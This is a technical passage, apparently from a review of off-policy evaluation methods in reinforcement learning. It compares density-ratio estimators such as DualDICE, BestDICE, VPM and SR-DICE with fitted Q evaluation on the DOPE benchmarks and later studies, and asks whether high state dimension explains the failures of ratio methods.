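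Kallus and Uehara reach the efficiency bound with a doubly robust estimator that combines a learned ratio with a learned $Q$. This works if the errors in both shrink slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$. For functions with two bounded derivatives, the standard nonparametric rate is that fast only in fewer than four dimensions. In 67 dimensions, both functions would need about 34 bounded derivatives. The theory describes well how the estimator behaves once both functions are known accurately enough, but gives much less information about whether that accuracy is achievable in a large state space.

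### How much of this is dimension?

The Gaussian calculation is weaker evidence against large state spaces than it looks, because each added coordinate brings its own shift of 0.5, which moves the target policy further from the data. If we hold the total shift fixed at its five-dimensional level and spread it over 67 coordinates, each one shifts by about 0.14 and the mean squared ratio stays at 3.5. The ratio is also unchanged if five coordinates shift by 0.5 and the other 62 don't shift at all. If all 67 coordinates were copies of a single measurement, the mean squared ratio would be 1.28. The coordinates of a real robot are somewhere between independent and identical, since the position of a foot largely follows from the joint angles. The calculation measures how poorly the data cover the states the target policy visits. Long state descriptions offer more ways for coverage to be poor, but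 a new policy that behaves much like the old one may have good coverage in any number of dimensions.

Poor coverage also hurts every method that makes no assumptions about the shape of the value function, as the lower bound on the error shows. Deterministic environments are an exception, and simulators are often deterministic. If the state and action fully determine the reward and next state, then $r+\gamma V^\pi(s')$ equals $Q^\pi(s,a)$ and the lower bound is zero. The only remaining difficulty is learning the functions.

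The nonparametric rate is relevant here, but it applies equally to $Q^\pi$ and $w$. Both are functions of the same state and action, so a rate that depends only on dimension and smoothness cannot explain why ratio methods would do worse than value methods. The rate also describes the worst case. In the Gaussian example, the ratio is $\exp\big(0.5(x_1+\dots+x_d)-0.125d\big)$. Its logarithm is linear, with 68 coefficients in 67 dimensions, so it is not hard to represent or, given samples from both distributions, to learn. The variance explodes in this example, but the example doesn't support the claim that ratios have complicated shapes.

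High dimension can make the density ratio harder to learn than the value function, or the reverse, if the two depend on different parts of the state. Suppose a robot's reward depends on its speed, and the log also records the colour of the floor, which influences nothing but differs between the places the two policies visit. The true ratio then depends on the colour even though the value function does not. A ratio that ignores the colour still gives the right value, by the error identity, which is the reason for trying to shrink the state before learning the ratio. The ratio can also be the simpler function. In the circular world that Liu and colleagues use as motivation, the state ratio is 1 everywhere, however complicated the rewards are.

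### Why ratios might be harder than values

Three differences between the two learning problems seem more promising as explanations, and dimension can make each of them worse.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $Q^\pi$ never exceeds 100, regardless of the state's dimension, but a density ratio has no such general limit. The guarantees for DualDICE, BestDICE and the estimators of Uehara and colleagues and of Kallus and Uehara all assume that the ratio is bounded, and in the Gaussian example it is not. In 67 dimensions, a network would have to output about 0.0002 for a typical record and several thousand for the rare records that account for most of the weight. The auxiliary function in DualDICE would have to average 1.9 billion over the starting states. Learning the logarithm of the ratio would make the range manageable, but the estimate would still depend on those rare records.

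Each round of FQE also has a target number for every record, but no record comes with its density ratio. The usual ways to estimate a ratio of two distributions, such as training a classifier to tell them apart, need samples from both, and Liu and colleagues point out that nobody has samples from the target policy's distribution. The flow condition gives only averages that the ratio has to match. An opposing critic may not be necessary, since *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) replaces it with a series of ordinary fits.

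The last difference is the saddle-point training itself. The lack of curvature already affects problems small enough to store in a table, and Yang and colleagues expect it to be more severe with continuous states and neural networks. If training fails for this reason, benchmarks would show poor results for density ratios, even though the ratio might be learnable by other means. Someone choosing an estimator today can mostly ignore this distinction, but it is very important for judging whether high dimension caused the failure.

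### What value methods need in return

FQE can fail even when its function class contains the exact value function $Q^\pi$, so learning value functions is not necessarily safer than learning density ratios. The usual guarantee requires Bellman completeness, which means that for every function $q$ in the class, the updated function $r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[q(s',a')]$ is also in the class. FQE approximates $Q^\pi$ by fitting a series of these updates. If the class cannot represent them, each round adds an error that later rounds may amplify.

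A small example, adapted from a well-known one by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, shows how bad this can get. There are two states, and both lead to the second. The reward is −0.98 in the first and 0.02 in the second, with $\gamma=0.99$, so the true values are 1 and 2. The function class has a single parameter $\theta$ and predicts $\theta$ for the first state and $2\theta$ for the second, which is exactly right at $\theta=1$. One update turns the predictions into $-0.98+1.98\theta$ and $0.02+1.98\theta$, and the second of these is twice the first only at $\theta=1$. The class is therefore not complete. If the data contain both states equally often, least squares gives

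$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 1.188\,\theta-0.188$$

Starting from $\theta=0$, the distance from the correct value grows by 18.8 per cent every round. After 50 rounds it is about 5,500.

The same class can also serve as the set of critics. Because it contains $Q^\pi$, the error identity implies that any ratio with zero flow residual on the class gives the exact policy value. The ratio class must therefore contain the true ratio or another ratio that meets this condition. Uehara and colleagues present this as the main theoretical attraction of ratio methods, because the two classes only need to contain the right functions, with no condition on intermediate updates. Van der Laan and Kallus explain that recovering the ratio itself, rather than just the value, also requires critics that can detect the errors of every candidate ratio. This requirement is much like Bellman completeness and may be just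 as restrictive.

It is hard to say how often completeness fails in practice, and Steier calls the condition "rarely checkable". It holds automatically when the function class is a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair, and a large neural network may come close to satisfying it. But it is no easier to check whether the true ratio lies in a given class.

The divergence in the example also depends heavily on the data. Van der Laan and Kallus trace it to the fact that the Bellman update is stable when errors are averaged over the target policy's occupancy, but the regression averages them over the logged data. An agent that starts in the first state spends 99 per cent of its discounted time in the second. Weighting the regression to match this occupancy lowers the factor from 1.188 to 0.992, so FQE converges, though slowly. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness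 via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) develops this remedy for the general case, using density ratios as the weights.

Experimental evidence also favors ratios. Yang and colleagues trained $\zeta$ and $Q$ together on a grid world, Cartpole and Reacher, and compared the policy values that each implied. The ratio gave better estimates throughout. When they multiplied the rewards by 10 or 100, or shifted them by 5 or 10, the estimates from $Q$ failed to converge in the same number of steps, while those from the ratio barely changed. Combining the two in the doubly robust form did not help, apparently because both were inaccurate. However, they learned $Q$ through saddle-point training rather than the repeated regressions of FQE, the value method that ratio methods usually compete with, so the comparison is weak evidence about FQE. The tests also included no state larger than Reacher's.

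## Fixed datasets with many candidate policies

DICE methods first did well on small tasks. Deep Off-Policy Evaluation (DOPE), the benchmark that Fu and colleagues released in 2021, includes a task whose state has 111 numbers, about ten times as many as Reacher's. Each DOPE task comes with one or more fixed datasets and 10 to 96 candidate policies, ranging from hopeless to expert, and an estimator must also evaluate every candidate. Having many candidates lets DOPE score ranking and selection as well as error, while the earlier comparison by Voloshin and colleagues scores only squared error.

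To find the true values, Fu and colleagues ran every policy in the simulator for at least 1,000 episodes, and for longer if the error bar was still above 0.666. The datasets contain no action probabilities, so importance sampling (IS) and the doubly robust estimator have to use a cloned behaviour policy. Deterministic target policies have no action densities from which to compute the ratios, so Fu and colleagues add Gaussian noise to them with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the action is a single number, a recorded action 0.1 away from the policy's choice then gets a density about 5 × 10²¹ times lower than the peak.

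The DICE methods need neither workaround. On paper DOPE is the setting they were built for, with long episodes and several unknown behaviour policies.

### Broad data and uneven data

DOPE has two halves, named after the existing dataset collections they use. The RL Unplugged half has nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies balance, swim, walk or handle objects. States have 5 to 67 dimensions and actions have 1 to 21. The data come from agents that were still learning these tasks, so they include both clumsy early episodes and skilled late ones. Fu and colleagues produced the candidate policies by training four offline learning algorithms on the same data, with various settings and three random seeds, and saving snapshots after 25,000 training steps, 50,000, 100,000 and so on. They consider these conditions close to ideal because the data are broad and a policy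 trained on them should visit similar states.

In the D4RL half, the candidate policies for each of four simulated bodies (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant) are 11 snapshots of an agent that learned by acting in the simulator. Each body has five datasets: one from a random policy, one from a mediocre policy, one from an expert, a mixture of the mediocre and expert data, and the training history of an agent up to the mediocre level. With the expert dataset, an estimator has to estimate the value of an early snapshot that keeps falling over, using data from an agent that rarely falls.

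The D4RL half also has four robot-hand tasks, some with only 5,000 to 11,000 transitions of human demonstration, and two kinds of maze. In Maze2D a ball rolls towards a goal, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot walks to the goal and gets a reward only on arrival. A planner that stores its route generated the maze data, so no policy that depends only on the current state can reproduce the behaviour exactly. This should hurt IS in particular, because its cloned behaviour policy has this limitation.

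### The estimators

Fu and colleagues tested two versions of fitted Q evaluation (FQE). FQE-L2 fits the value function by least squares, while FQE-D learns a distribution of returns. They also tested two kinds of learned simulator. The feed-forward model predicts all the coordinates of the next state at once. The autoregressive model predicts them one after another, and each prediction can use the coordinates already predicted:

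$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}P(s'_i\mid s,a,s'_1,\dots,s'_{i-1})$$

This matters when coordinates depend on each other. For example, if a robot's knee could end up either bent with the foot raised or straight with the foot on the ground, a model that samples the two coordinates independently will sometimes produce a bent knee with the foot on the ground. The simulated run then continues from an impossible posture.

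Two estimators, BestDICE and the variational power method (VPM), learn density ratios. VPM also works without the behaviour policy. It uses the fact that the target policy's long-run occupancy stays the same after one more step under that policy. VPM starts from a guess at the ratio, computes what the ratio would be one step later, and repeats.

The earlier two-state example, with 80 per cent of the data in the first state, shows how this converges. Suppose the target policy moves from the first state to the second with probability 0.35 and back with probability 0.15, so that in the long run it spends 70 per cent of its time in the second. Both ratios start at 1, which corresponds to the data's own shares. After one step, the second state's share is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.45, so its ratio is 0.45/0.2 = 2.25. The next two rounds give 2.88 and 3.19, approaching the true ratio of 3.5. With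 continuous states, a network has to learn each new ratio from samples, and its errors can carry over into the next round, much as they do in FQE.

### Results with broad data

These are medians over the nine RL Unplugged tasks. Regret@5 is scaled so that 0 corresponds to the best policy in the set and 1 to the worst.

| | Rank correlation | Absolute error | Regret@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 0.90 | 9.71 | 0.04 |
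| FQE-L2 | 0.70 | 27.91 | 0.30 |
| FQE-D | 0.69 | 12.66 | 0.11 |
| Feed-forward model | 0.64 | 30.12 | 0.24 |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 | 24.63 | 0.30 |
| VPM | 0.01 | 46.22 | 0.41 |
| BestDICE | −0.11 | 31.42 | 0.44 |
| IS | −0.17 | 44.29 | 0.54 |

Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.995, so no policy value can exceed 200. BestDICE's typical error of 31 is large, but hardly worse than that of the feed-forward model or FQE-L2. However, those two methods rank policies usefully, while BestDICE ranks them no better than chance. A ratio estimate that stays close to 1 everywhere could produce this pattern, because it gives every candidate roughly the average value in the data. But this can't fully explain the results, because on the ball-insertion task BestDICE is off by 103 on average, more than half the possible range.

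If the candidates' values were spread evenly between worst and best, five policies picked at random from a large set would have an average regret of about 0.17. The two ratio methods and IS all have considerably higher regret. This comparison is rough because the true values are not evenly spread and an estimator's top five may be near-identical snapshots from one training run. Still, a team that used BestDICE to choose five policies for a real trial would have gained little from it and may well have done better choosing at random.

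The better methods also fail on some tasks. Fu and colleagues plotted estimates against true values for the tasks on which the autoregressive model and FQE-D differ most. The autoregressive model gives all the policies similar values on the tasks where it does worse. When FQE-D is the less accurate method, it badly overestimates the poor policies, which is the more dangerous mistake when choosing a policy to run.

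### Results with uneven data

Fu and colleagues report that rank correlation drops from 0.69 in the first half to 0.25 in the second, but they don't break this down by method. The medians show that the change varies widely. FQE-L2 falls from 0.70 to 0.21 and the doubly robust estimator from 0.55 to 0.26. BestDICE and VPM, which started near zero, fall only slightly, from −0.11 to −0.19 and from 0.01 to −0.05. IS improves from −0.17 to 0.23. The D4RL tables don't include the learned simulators, so it is unclear how the best method from the first half would have performed there.

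The D4RL tables list rank correlations for 25 datasets. Averaging them by task gives:

| Task | Numbers in the state | Datasets | BestDICE | VPM | IS | FQE-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 4 | 2 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 4 | −0.34 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 5 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Hand: open a door | 39 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
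| Hand: move a ball | 39 | 1 | −0.27 | 0.39 | 0.52 | −0.57 |
| Hand: twirl a pen | 45 | 1 | −0.53 | 0.08 | −0.45 | −0.01 |
| Hand: hammer a nail | 46 | 2 | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Ant | 111 | 5 | −0.25 | −0.18 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

A rank correlation from a single dataset is unreliable here, because with 11 candidates random guessing gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.32. But BestDICE's rank correlation is negative on 19 of the 25 datasets, so reversing its ranking would have given a better one on most of them. If each sign were an independent coin toss, 19 or more would be negative less than 1 per cent of the time. The true probability is higher, because datasets for the same task share their candidates.

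BestDICE does better on absolute error. Its average error is 122 on Hopper with random data, against 261 for FQE-L2, and 22 on the smallest Maze2D maze, against 80. Both are the lowest errors in the comparison. Yet its rank correlation on that Hopper dataset is −0.13, so, as in the earlier example of three policies, low error does not guarantee a correct ranking.

The choice of dataset can greatly change a method's rank correlation even when the task and the candidate policies stay the same. In the nail-hammering task, VPM's rank correlation is −0.77 with data from an imitation learner and human demonstrators, and 0.39 with expert data. On Walker2d, BestDICE's is −0.37 with expert data and 0.55 with the practice history. The state has the same dimension in each pair, so dimension cannot explain these differences, which are two to three times as large as the reported uncertainty.

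Fu and colleagues conclude that no method achieved a good absolute error on AntMaze and that only IS had a rank correlation consistently above zero, despite its poor fit to the planner's behaviour. Across the six AntMaze datasets, the errors range from 0.11 to 0.78 for FQE-L2 and from 0.14 to 0.85 for IS, while BestDICE has errors of 2.4 to 19.6 on five of them. The robot is rewarded only at the goal, so if it receives the reward once, no policy can be worth more than 1. BestDICE can still have an error as large as 19.6 because, with a discount factor of 0.995, its estimate is 200 times the reweighted average reward. Wrongly placing a tenth of the total weight on records with a reward of 1 is enough to add about 20 to the estimate.

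VPM's errors on AntMaze, between 0.02 and 0.26, are mostly the lowest in the comparison. They may be weak evidence that VPM works well, although they seem to contradict the authors' verdict. If most candidates rarely reach the goal, an estimator that returns nearly zero for every policy will be nearly right. On one of the large mazes, VPM has an error of 0.02 and a regret@1 of 0.88, so its estimates are almost perfect on average, but the policy it ranks highest is one of the worst.

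### Does performance fall with dimension?

If high-dimensional states were the main problem for density ratios, BestDICE and VPM should do well on tasks with low-dimensional states and worse on those with high-dimensional states. The RL Unplugged half tests this better because it has more candidate policies per task and more uniform data. The last row gives the rank correlation between each column and state dimension.

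| Task | Numbers in the state | BestDICE | VPM | IS | FQE-L2 | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 5 | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Finger, turn hard | 12 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.45 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Cheetah run | 17 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Fish swim | 24 | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.17 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Walker stand | 24 | −0.11 | −0.35 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
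| Walker walk | 24 | −0.58 | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Insert ball | 44 | 0.19 | 0.61 | −0.72 | 0.70 | −0.33 |
| Insert peg | 44 | −0.35 | 0.41 | −0.25 | −0.48 | 0.47 |
| Humanoid run | 67 | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.91 | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| **Correlation with dimension** | | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.20 | −0.46 | −0.23 |

The ratio methods do badly, but they do not get worse as the state dimension grows. VPM's best result is on a task with 44 dimensions, and it does better on each of the three largest tasks than on any of the three smallest. BestDICE's worst and best scores both come from tasks with 24 dimensions. FQE-L2 may decline as the dimension grows. With only nine tasks, however, a correlation between dimension and performance would have to reach about 0.7 in either direction to stand out from chance, and none of these methods reaches that level.

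The other measures don't support the explanation either. The rank correlation between dimension and absolute error is 0.33 for BestDICE, but it is slightly higher for FQE-L2, at 0.43. Across the nine D4RL tasks in the earlier table, the correlation between dimension and ranking performance is −0.23 for BestDICE, −0.12 for VPM and 0.03 for FQE-L2. These are in the expected order, but the differences are far too small to mean much.

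These results don't show that dimension is harmless. BestDICE already performs at chance on Cartpole, which has five dimensions, so its results can't show whether higher dimension makes it worse. The tasks also differ in other ways. Humanoid, which has the largest state, has 3 million transitions to Cartpole's 40,000, and the extra data could hide a real effect of dimension. A clean test would keep the task, the policies and the amount of data fixed and vary only the state. The DOPE results do rule out the simple account in which density ratios work until the state gets large, because something other than high dimension makes these two methods fail on Cartpole.

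The humanoid results are odd for another reason. IS should do badly with 21-dimensional actions and long episodes, yet it ranks the candidates with a correlation of 0.91. FQE-L2 has a correlation of −0.02, and even the best of its top five picks has a regret of 0.99, nearly as bad as the worst policy available. One guess is that when the weights explode and the estimator normalises them, one trajectory dominates, so the estimate is roughly the return of the recorded episode most like the target policy. That could rank the policies well if the data contain a similar episode for each of them, but it doesn't explain why IS has a correlation of −0.72 on ball insertion.

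### Two explanations from the benchmark's creators

Fu and colleagues call the weak performance of BestDICE and VPM "somewhat surprising" because both had looked promising in other settings. They tentatively offer two explanations.

Their first explanation concerns how the policies relate to the data. In most tests of OPE the behaviour policy is a noisy copy of the target policy, and in their experience every method does better that way. In RL Unplugged the data come from whole training histories. This alone doesn't explain why ratio methods degrade more than others. A plausible reason is that if a candidate behaves like only a small part of the data, the ratio estimate depends on those few records, as in the earlier coverage example, while FQE can learn from all of them.

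The second explanation is that value and model methods have had more tuning. Researchers have spent years improving networks and optimisers for learning policies on the same simulated bodies, and FQE and learned simulators may benefit from that work. The results support this indirectly. On humanoid, FQE-D scores 0.74 and FQE-L2 scores −0.02. On peg insertion, the autoregressive model's error is under 10, compared with 121 for the feed-forward model. If design details matter that much, two implementations are weak evidence of what density ratios can do. However, Fu and colleagues tuned VPM on Cartpole using the true policy values, and it still scored only 0.01.

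### Newer scores on the same policies

Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH-OPE*, return to DOPE's policies with a new kind of learned simulator and include a density-ratio baseline. Their simulator is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. It generates eight steps of behaviour at a time, starting each stretch from the last state of the one before. To imitate the target policy, the method nudges every denoising step in the direction

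$$g=\alpha\,\nabla\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\lambda\,\nabla\sum_t\log\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The first term favours actions that the target policy would take. The second steers the model away from the actions the behaviour policy usually takes, which it would otherwise reproduce. This works best when $\lambda$ is positive but smaller than $\alpha$. Short stretches also help in theory. If the action ratio never exceeds 1.8, the error bound contains 1.8⁸, or about 110, whereas a bound for whole 768-step episodes would contain 1.8⁷⁶⁸.

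The density-ratio baseline uses a kernel, like the method of Liu and colleagues, but does not need the behaviour policy. These are the rank correlations:

| Task | Numbers in the state | Density ratio | FQE | Step-by-step model | STITCH-OPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | −0.40 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.09 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
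| Walker2d | 17 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.80 | −0.03 | 0.32 | 0.87 |

The density ratio performs best on the tasks with the largest state spaces, the opposite of what we would expect if high dimension were the cause of its failures. Its regret@1 falls steadily down the table, from 0.85 on Pendulum to less than 0.01 on HalfCheetah, where it also has a lower error than STITCH-OPE. But five tasks are too few to establish that density ratios work better in larger state spaces, and Pendulum and Acrobot have only five candidate policies each.

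Goli and colleagues gave the baseline an advantage by trying five kernel widths and reporting the one with the lowest true error, which requires already knowing the policy's true value. They also tried DICE variants but left them out because the results were unsatisfactory, so the table shows the ratio method that worked best.

On the mediocre-policy dataset for HalfCheetah, BestDICE had a regret@1 of 0.82 in DOPE, while the kernel method had less than 0.01 on the same dataset. The discount factor and episode length may differ, and the choice of kernel width favoured the kernel method, but the state has 17 dimensions in both cases. The method of learning the ratio therefore seems to matter more than the number of state dimensions.

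Other scores also differ between the two papers. FQE's rank correlation on Walker2d is −0.09 in DOPE and 0.41 in *STITCH-OPE*, so it would be a mistake to combine their results in one ranking. *STITCH-OPE* also covers only three of DOPE's tasks, none with more than 17 dimensions, which leaves the humanoid, the hand and the 111-dimensional Ant untested. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes DualDICE in a comparison on three D4RL benchmarks, but it evaluates its own policies.

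Another experiment separates the effect of horizon from that of dimension. Goli and colleagues lengthened Hopper episodes from 128 steps to 1,000 and kept the 11-dimensional state. The logarithm of the error rose by 3.0 for IS and 1.5 for FQE. Longer episodes have larger returns, which increases every method's error, but the error of IS grew by much more than this explains. The experiment did not include density-ratio estimation, whose main claimed advantage is insensitivity to the horizon.

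### Estimators trained on synthetic problems

A more recent approach is to learn the estimator from data. Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, generate thousands of small artificial decision problems, compute the exact value of a target policy in each, and train a network to predict that value from a limited set of trajectories. Given the data and target policy for a new problem, the network returns an estimate in one pass, without further training.

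In four domains with finite sets of states, including one built from intensive-care records, networks trained for each domain cut the average error by 20 to 67 per cent relative to the best existing method. Much of this improvement can come from training on the artificial problems. In the grid-world domain, a network given no data from the new problem had an error of 0.81, compared with 0.79 with the data. But in the vehicle-dispatch domain, removing the data raised the error from 0.32 to 1.05.

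The network needs a separate entry for every state-action pair, so it cannot run on DOPE's continuous states. One of its baselines is nevertheless informative about density ratios. Yu and colleagues include a tabular form of marginalized importance sampling, and its errors are within 2 per cent of FQE's in all four domains:

| Average absolute error | Grid world | Tumour treatment | Vehicle dispatch | Intensive care |
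|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalized importance sampling | 0.982 | 2.293 | 13.069 | 0.461 |
| FQE | 0.982 | 2.329 | 13.248 | 0.467 |
| Weighted per-decision IS | 1.519 | 1.229 | 0.566 | 0.199 |
| Network trained for the domain | 0.765 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.065 |

With a table, FQE and marginalized importance sampling nearly tie because they compute almost the same sum in opposite directions. FQE carries estimated rewards backwards through the recorded transitions, while marginalized importance sampling carries estimated state frequencies forwards through them. Reweighting by occupancy is therefore not inherently worse than learning values. The large gap in DOPE appears only when the ratio has to be represented by networks and found by an optimiser.

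## Experiments that replace the ratio-learning procedure

Density-ratio estimates in the DOPE results could fail because the state has too many dimensions or because the training procedure did not find the correct ratio. Experiments that change the procedure but keep the same high-dimensional states help separate these causes. If another procedure can learn the ratio on those states, their dimension cannot be the whole explanation.

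### Learning expected features instead of solving a saddle point

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2021) propose SR-DICE in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling*. It starts from the same quadratic objective as DualDICE, $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_D[x^2]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x]$, but avoids the change of variables and the opposing network by treating $x$ as an imaginary reward. The second expectation is then $1-\gamma$ times the target policy's value for that reward, and deep reinforcement learning already has workable methods for learning values.

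The difficulty is that $x$ changes throughout training, and each change would require a new value function. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, avoids this. It stores how often, with discounting, a policy will visit each state in future, so the value for any reward follows by multiplication. For continuous states, one replaces visits by features. If $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of features, the successor representation is their expected discounted sum:

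$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

A reward of the form $\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi$ then has the value function $\mathbf{w}\cdot\psi^\pi$ for every choice of $\mathbf{w}$.

Training has three stages. In the simulated-robot experiments, a network first compresses each state-action pair into 256 features from which it can reconstruct the action, the reward and the next state. Another network then learns $\psi^\pi$ by fitting $\phi(s,a)+\gamma\psi(s',a')$, with $a'$ drawn from the target policy. This is much like FQE with features in place of rewards. Finally, SR-DICE sets the ratio to $\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi(s,a)$ and chooses $\mathbf{w}$ to minimise

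$$J(\mathbf{w})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi(s,a))^2\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\psi^\pi(s_0,a_0)\big]$$

This last problem is convex and has no opposing function. In the two-state example, the features can mark which state the agent is in. The average successor representation at the start is 30 discounted visits to the first state and 70 to the second. The loss is therefore $0.4w_1^2-0.3w_1+0.1w_2^2-0.7w_2$, which is minimized at the true ratios, 0.375 and 3.5.

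### The same estimate by two routes

Anyone who has learned $\psi^\pi$ can also estimate the policy value without a ratio, by fitting weights $\mathbf{u}$ so that $\mathbf{u}\cdot\phi$ predicts the recorded rewards and then averaging $\mathbf{u}\cdot\psi^\pi$ over the starting states. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this direct estimate and the SR-DICE estimate are identical, even when the learned $\psi$ is wrong. The proof needs only three averages:

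$$M=\mathbb{E}_D[\phi\phi^\top],\qquad \mathbf{c}=\mathbb{E}_D[\phi\,r],\qquad \mathbf{b}=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0[\psi]$$

Least squares gives the reward weights $\mathbf{u}=M^{-1}\mathbf{c}$, so the direct estimate per step is $\mathbf{b}^\top M^{-1}\mathbf{c}$. Minimising $J$ gives $\mathbf{w}=M^{-1}\mathbf{b}$, and reweighting the rewards gives $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}$, which equals the direct estimate because $M$ is symmetric. In practice the two estimates can differ only if the optimiser stops before reaching the minimum.

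So SR-DICE offers a usable ratio but no better estimate of the policy value. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that "there is not a strong argument for using SR-DICE for policy evaluation". The ratio has other uses, such as imitation learning and correcting the state distribution when improving a policy. But the procedure moves most of the difficulty into learning $\psi$, which involves 256 functions instead of one and can diverge for the same reasons as FQE.

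### Results on simulated bodies

The main experiments use five simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with states of 11 to 376 dimensions. The largest state belongs to a version of the humanoid, which has 67 dimensions in DOPE. The target policy is a trained policy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the data come from the same trained policy with more noise.

| | Easy setting | Hard setting |
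|---|---|---|
| Recorded transitions | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Standard deviation of the behaviour policy's noise | 0.133 | 0.2 |
| Share of actions chosen completely at random | none | 20 per cent |

The comparison includes DualDICE, GradientDICE, the direct successor estimate and deep TD. Deep TD is a neural-network method related to FQE that updates its value function a little at a time. The comparison also includes a naive baseline, the behaviour policy's average reward. The discount factor is 0.99 and each method has ten runs.

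In the easy setting, SR-DICE clearly beats the two older ratio methods on every body except the humanoid, where GradientDICE is about as accurate. The naive baseline often beats all of them, mostly because the two policies are close. In the hard setting, SR-DICE again beats the older ratio methods, DualDICE is especially unstable, and deep TD is the most accurate method on every body. SR-DICE and the direct successor estimate perform alike in both settings, as the theorem implies.

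In these experiments, the older ratio methods trail deep TD even though the behaviour policy is a noisy copy of the target policy, which should suit ratio methods. This weakens Fu and colleagues' suggestion that ratio methods did badly in DOPE because the data came from policies unlike the target.

### Results on Atari games

Fujimoto and colleagues used Atari games to test a much larger state. The network's input is four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The target policy always takes the action that a trained agent rates highest, and the behaviour policy does the same but takes a random action 10 per cent of the time. Each dataset has a million transitions, and they ran each method three times.

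DualDICE and GradientDICE diverge, often with errors of many orders of magnitude. SR-DICE, the direct successor estimate and deep TD all stay stable and perform similarly, but they are biased, and the naive baseline beats them by a fair margin on most games. The results are much the same when the behaviour policy is noisier or comes from a separately trained agent, except that in the second case the direct successor estimate beats the naive baseline on Asterix.

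The experiment clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so the true average reward per step lies in that range. Any estimate made with positive ratios that average 1 also lies in that range, however badly they match the true ratio. Poor coverage or too little data could therefore make such an estimate wrong by at most 2, so an error of many orders of magnitude means that the learned ratios have diverged. The shift between the policies is also mild, since the target policy's action is at most 1.11 times as likely under the target policy as under the behaviour policy.

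The settings may partly explain why the ratio methods diverged on Atari. On the simulated bodies, these methods trained on batches of 2,048 records, as the DualDICE paper recommends, and Fujimoto and colleagues tuned the learning rates of DualDICE and GradientDICE. On Atari, the methods used batches of 32 and the standard settings for game-playing agents. The divergence shows that the older methods are fragile, but careful tuning might have prevented it.

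### How accurate are the ratios?

The matching value estimates do not show that the ratios of SR-DICE are as good as the value estimates of deep reinforcement learning, although Fujimoto and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion. Under the theorem, the two estimates agree for any $\psi$, including a useless one. Suppose that in the two-state example the network learned 10 visits to the first state instead of 30, and the correct 70 to the second. Both value estimates would be 0.7 per step, which is the true value, but the ratio in the first state would be 0.125, a third of what it should be.

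A better test in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* relies on the fact that only the true ratio gives the right value for every possible reward. It takes the ratios learned in the hard setting and applies them to 1,000 reward functions from randomly initialised networks. The original results are averages of the logarithm of half the squared error. If the logarithm is natural, they correspond to these typical errors, as percentages of the average reward in the data:

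| Body | Numbers in the state | SR-DICE | GradientDICE | DualDICE | Share of rewards on which SR-DICE is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 6 | 20 | 74 | 80 per cent |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7 | 22 | 100 | 83 per cent |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 19 | 45 | 82 per cent |
| Ant | 111 | 6 | 29 | 64 | 82 per cent |
| Humanoid | 376 | 5 | 25 | 52 | 99 per cent |

This is much stronger evidence for SR-DICE than the theorem. It also fits badly with Fujimoto and colleagues' claim that the older methods scale poorly to high dimensions. GradientDICE is slightly worse on the two largest bodies, but DualDICE has its largest error at 17 dimensions and a smaller one at 376. Both are already inaccurate on Hopper. The random rewards may be easier on some bodies than on others, so an effect of dimension is still possible, but the table shows little sign of one.

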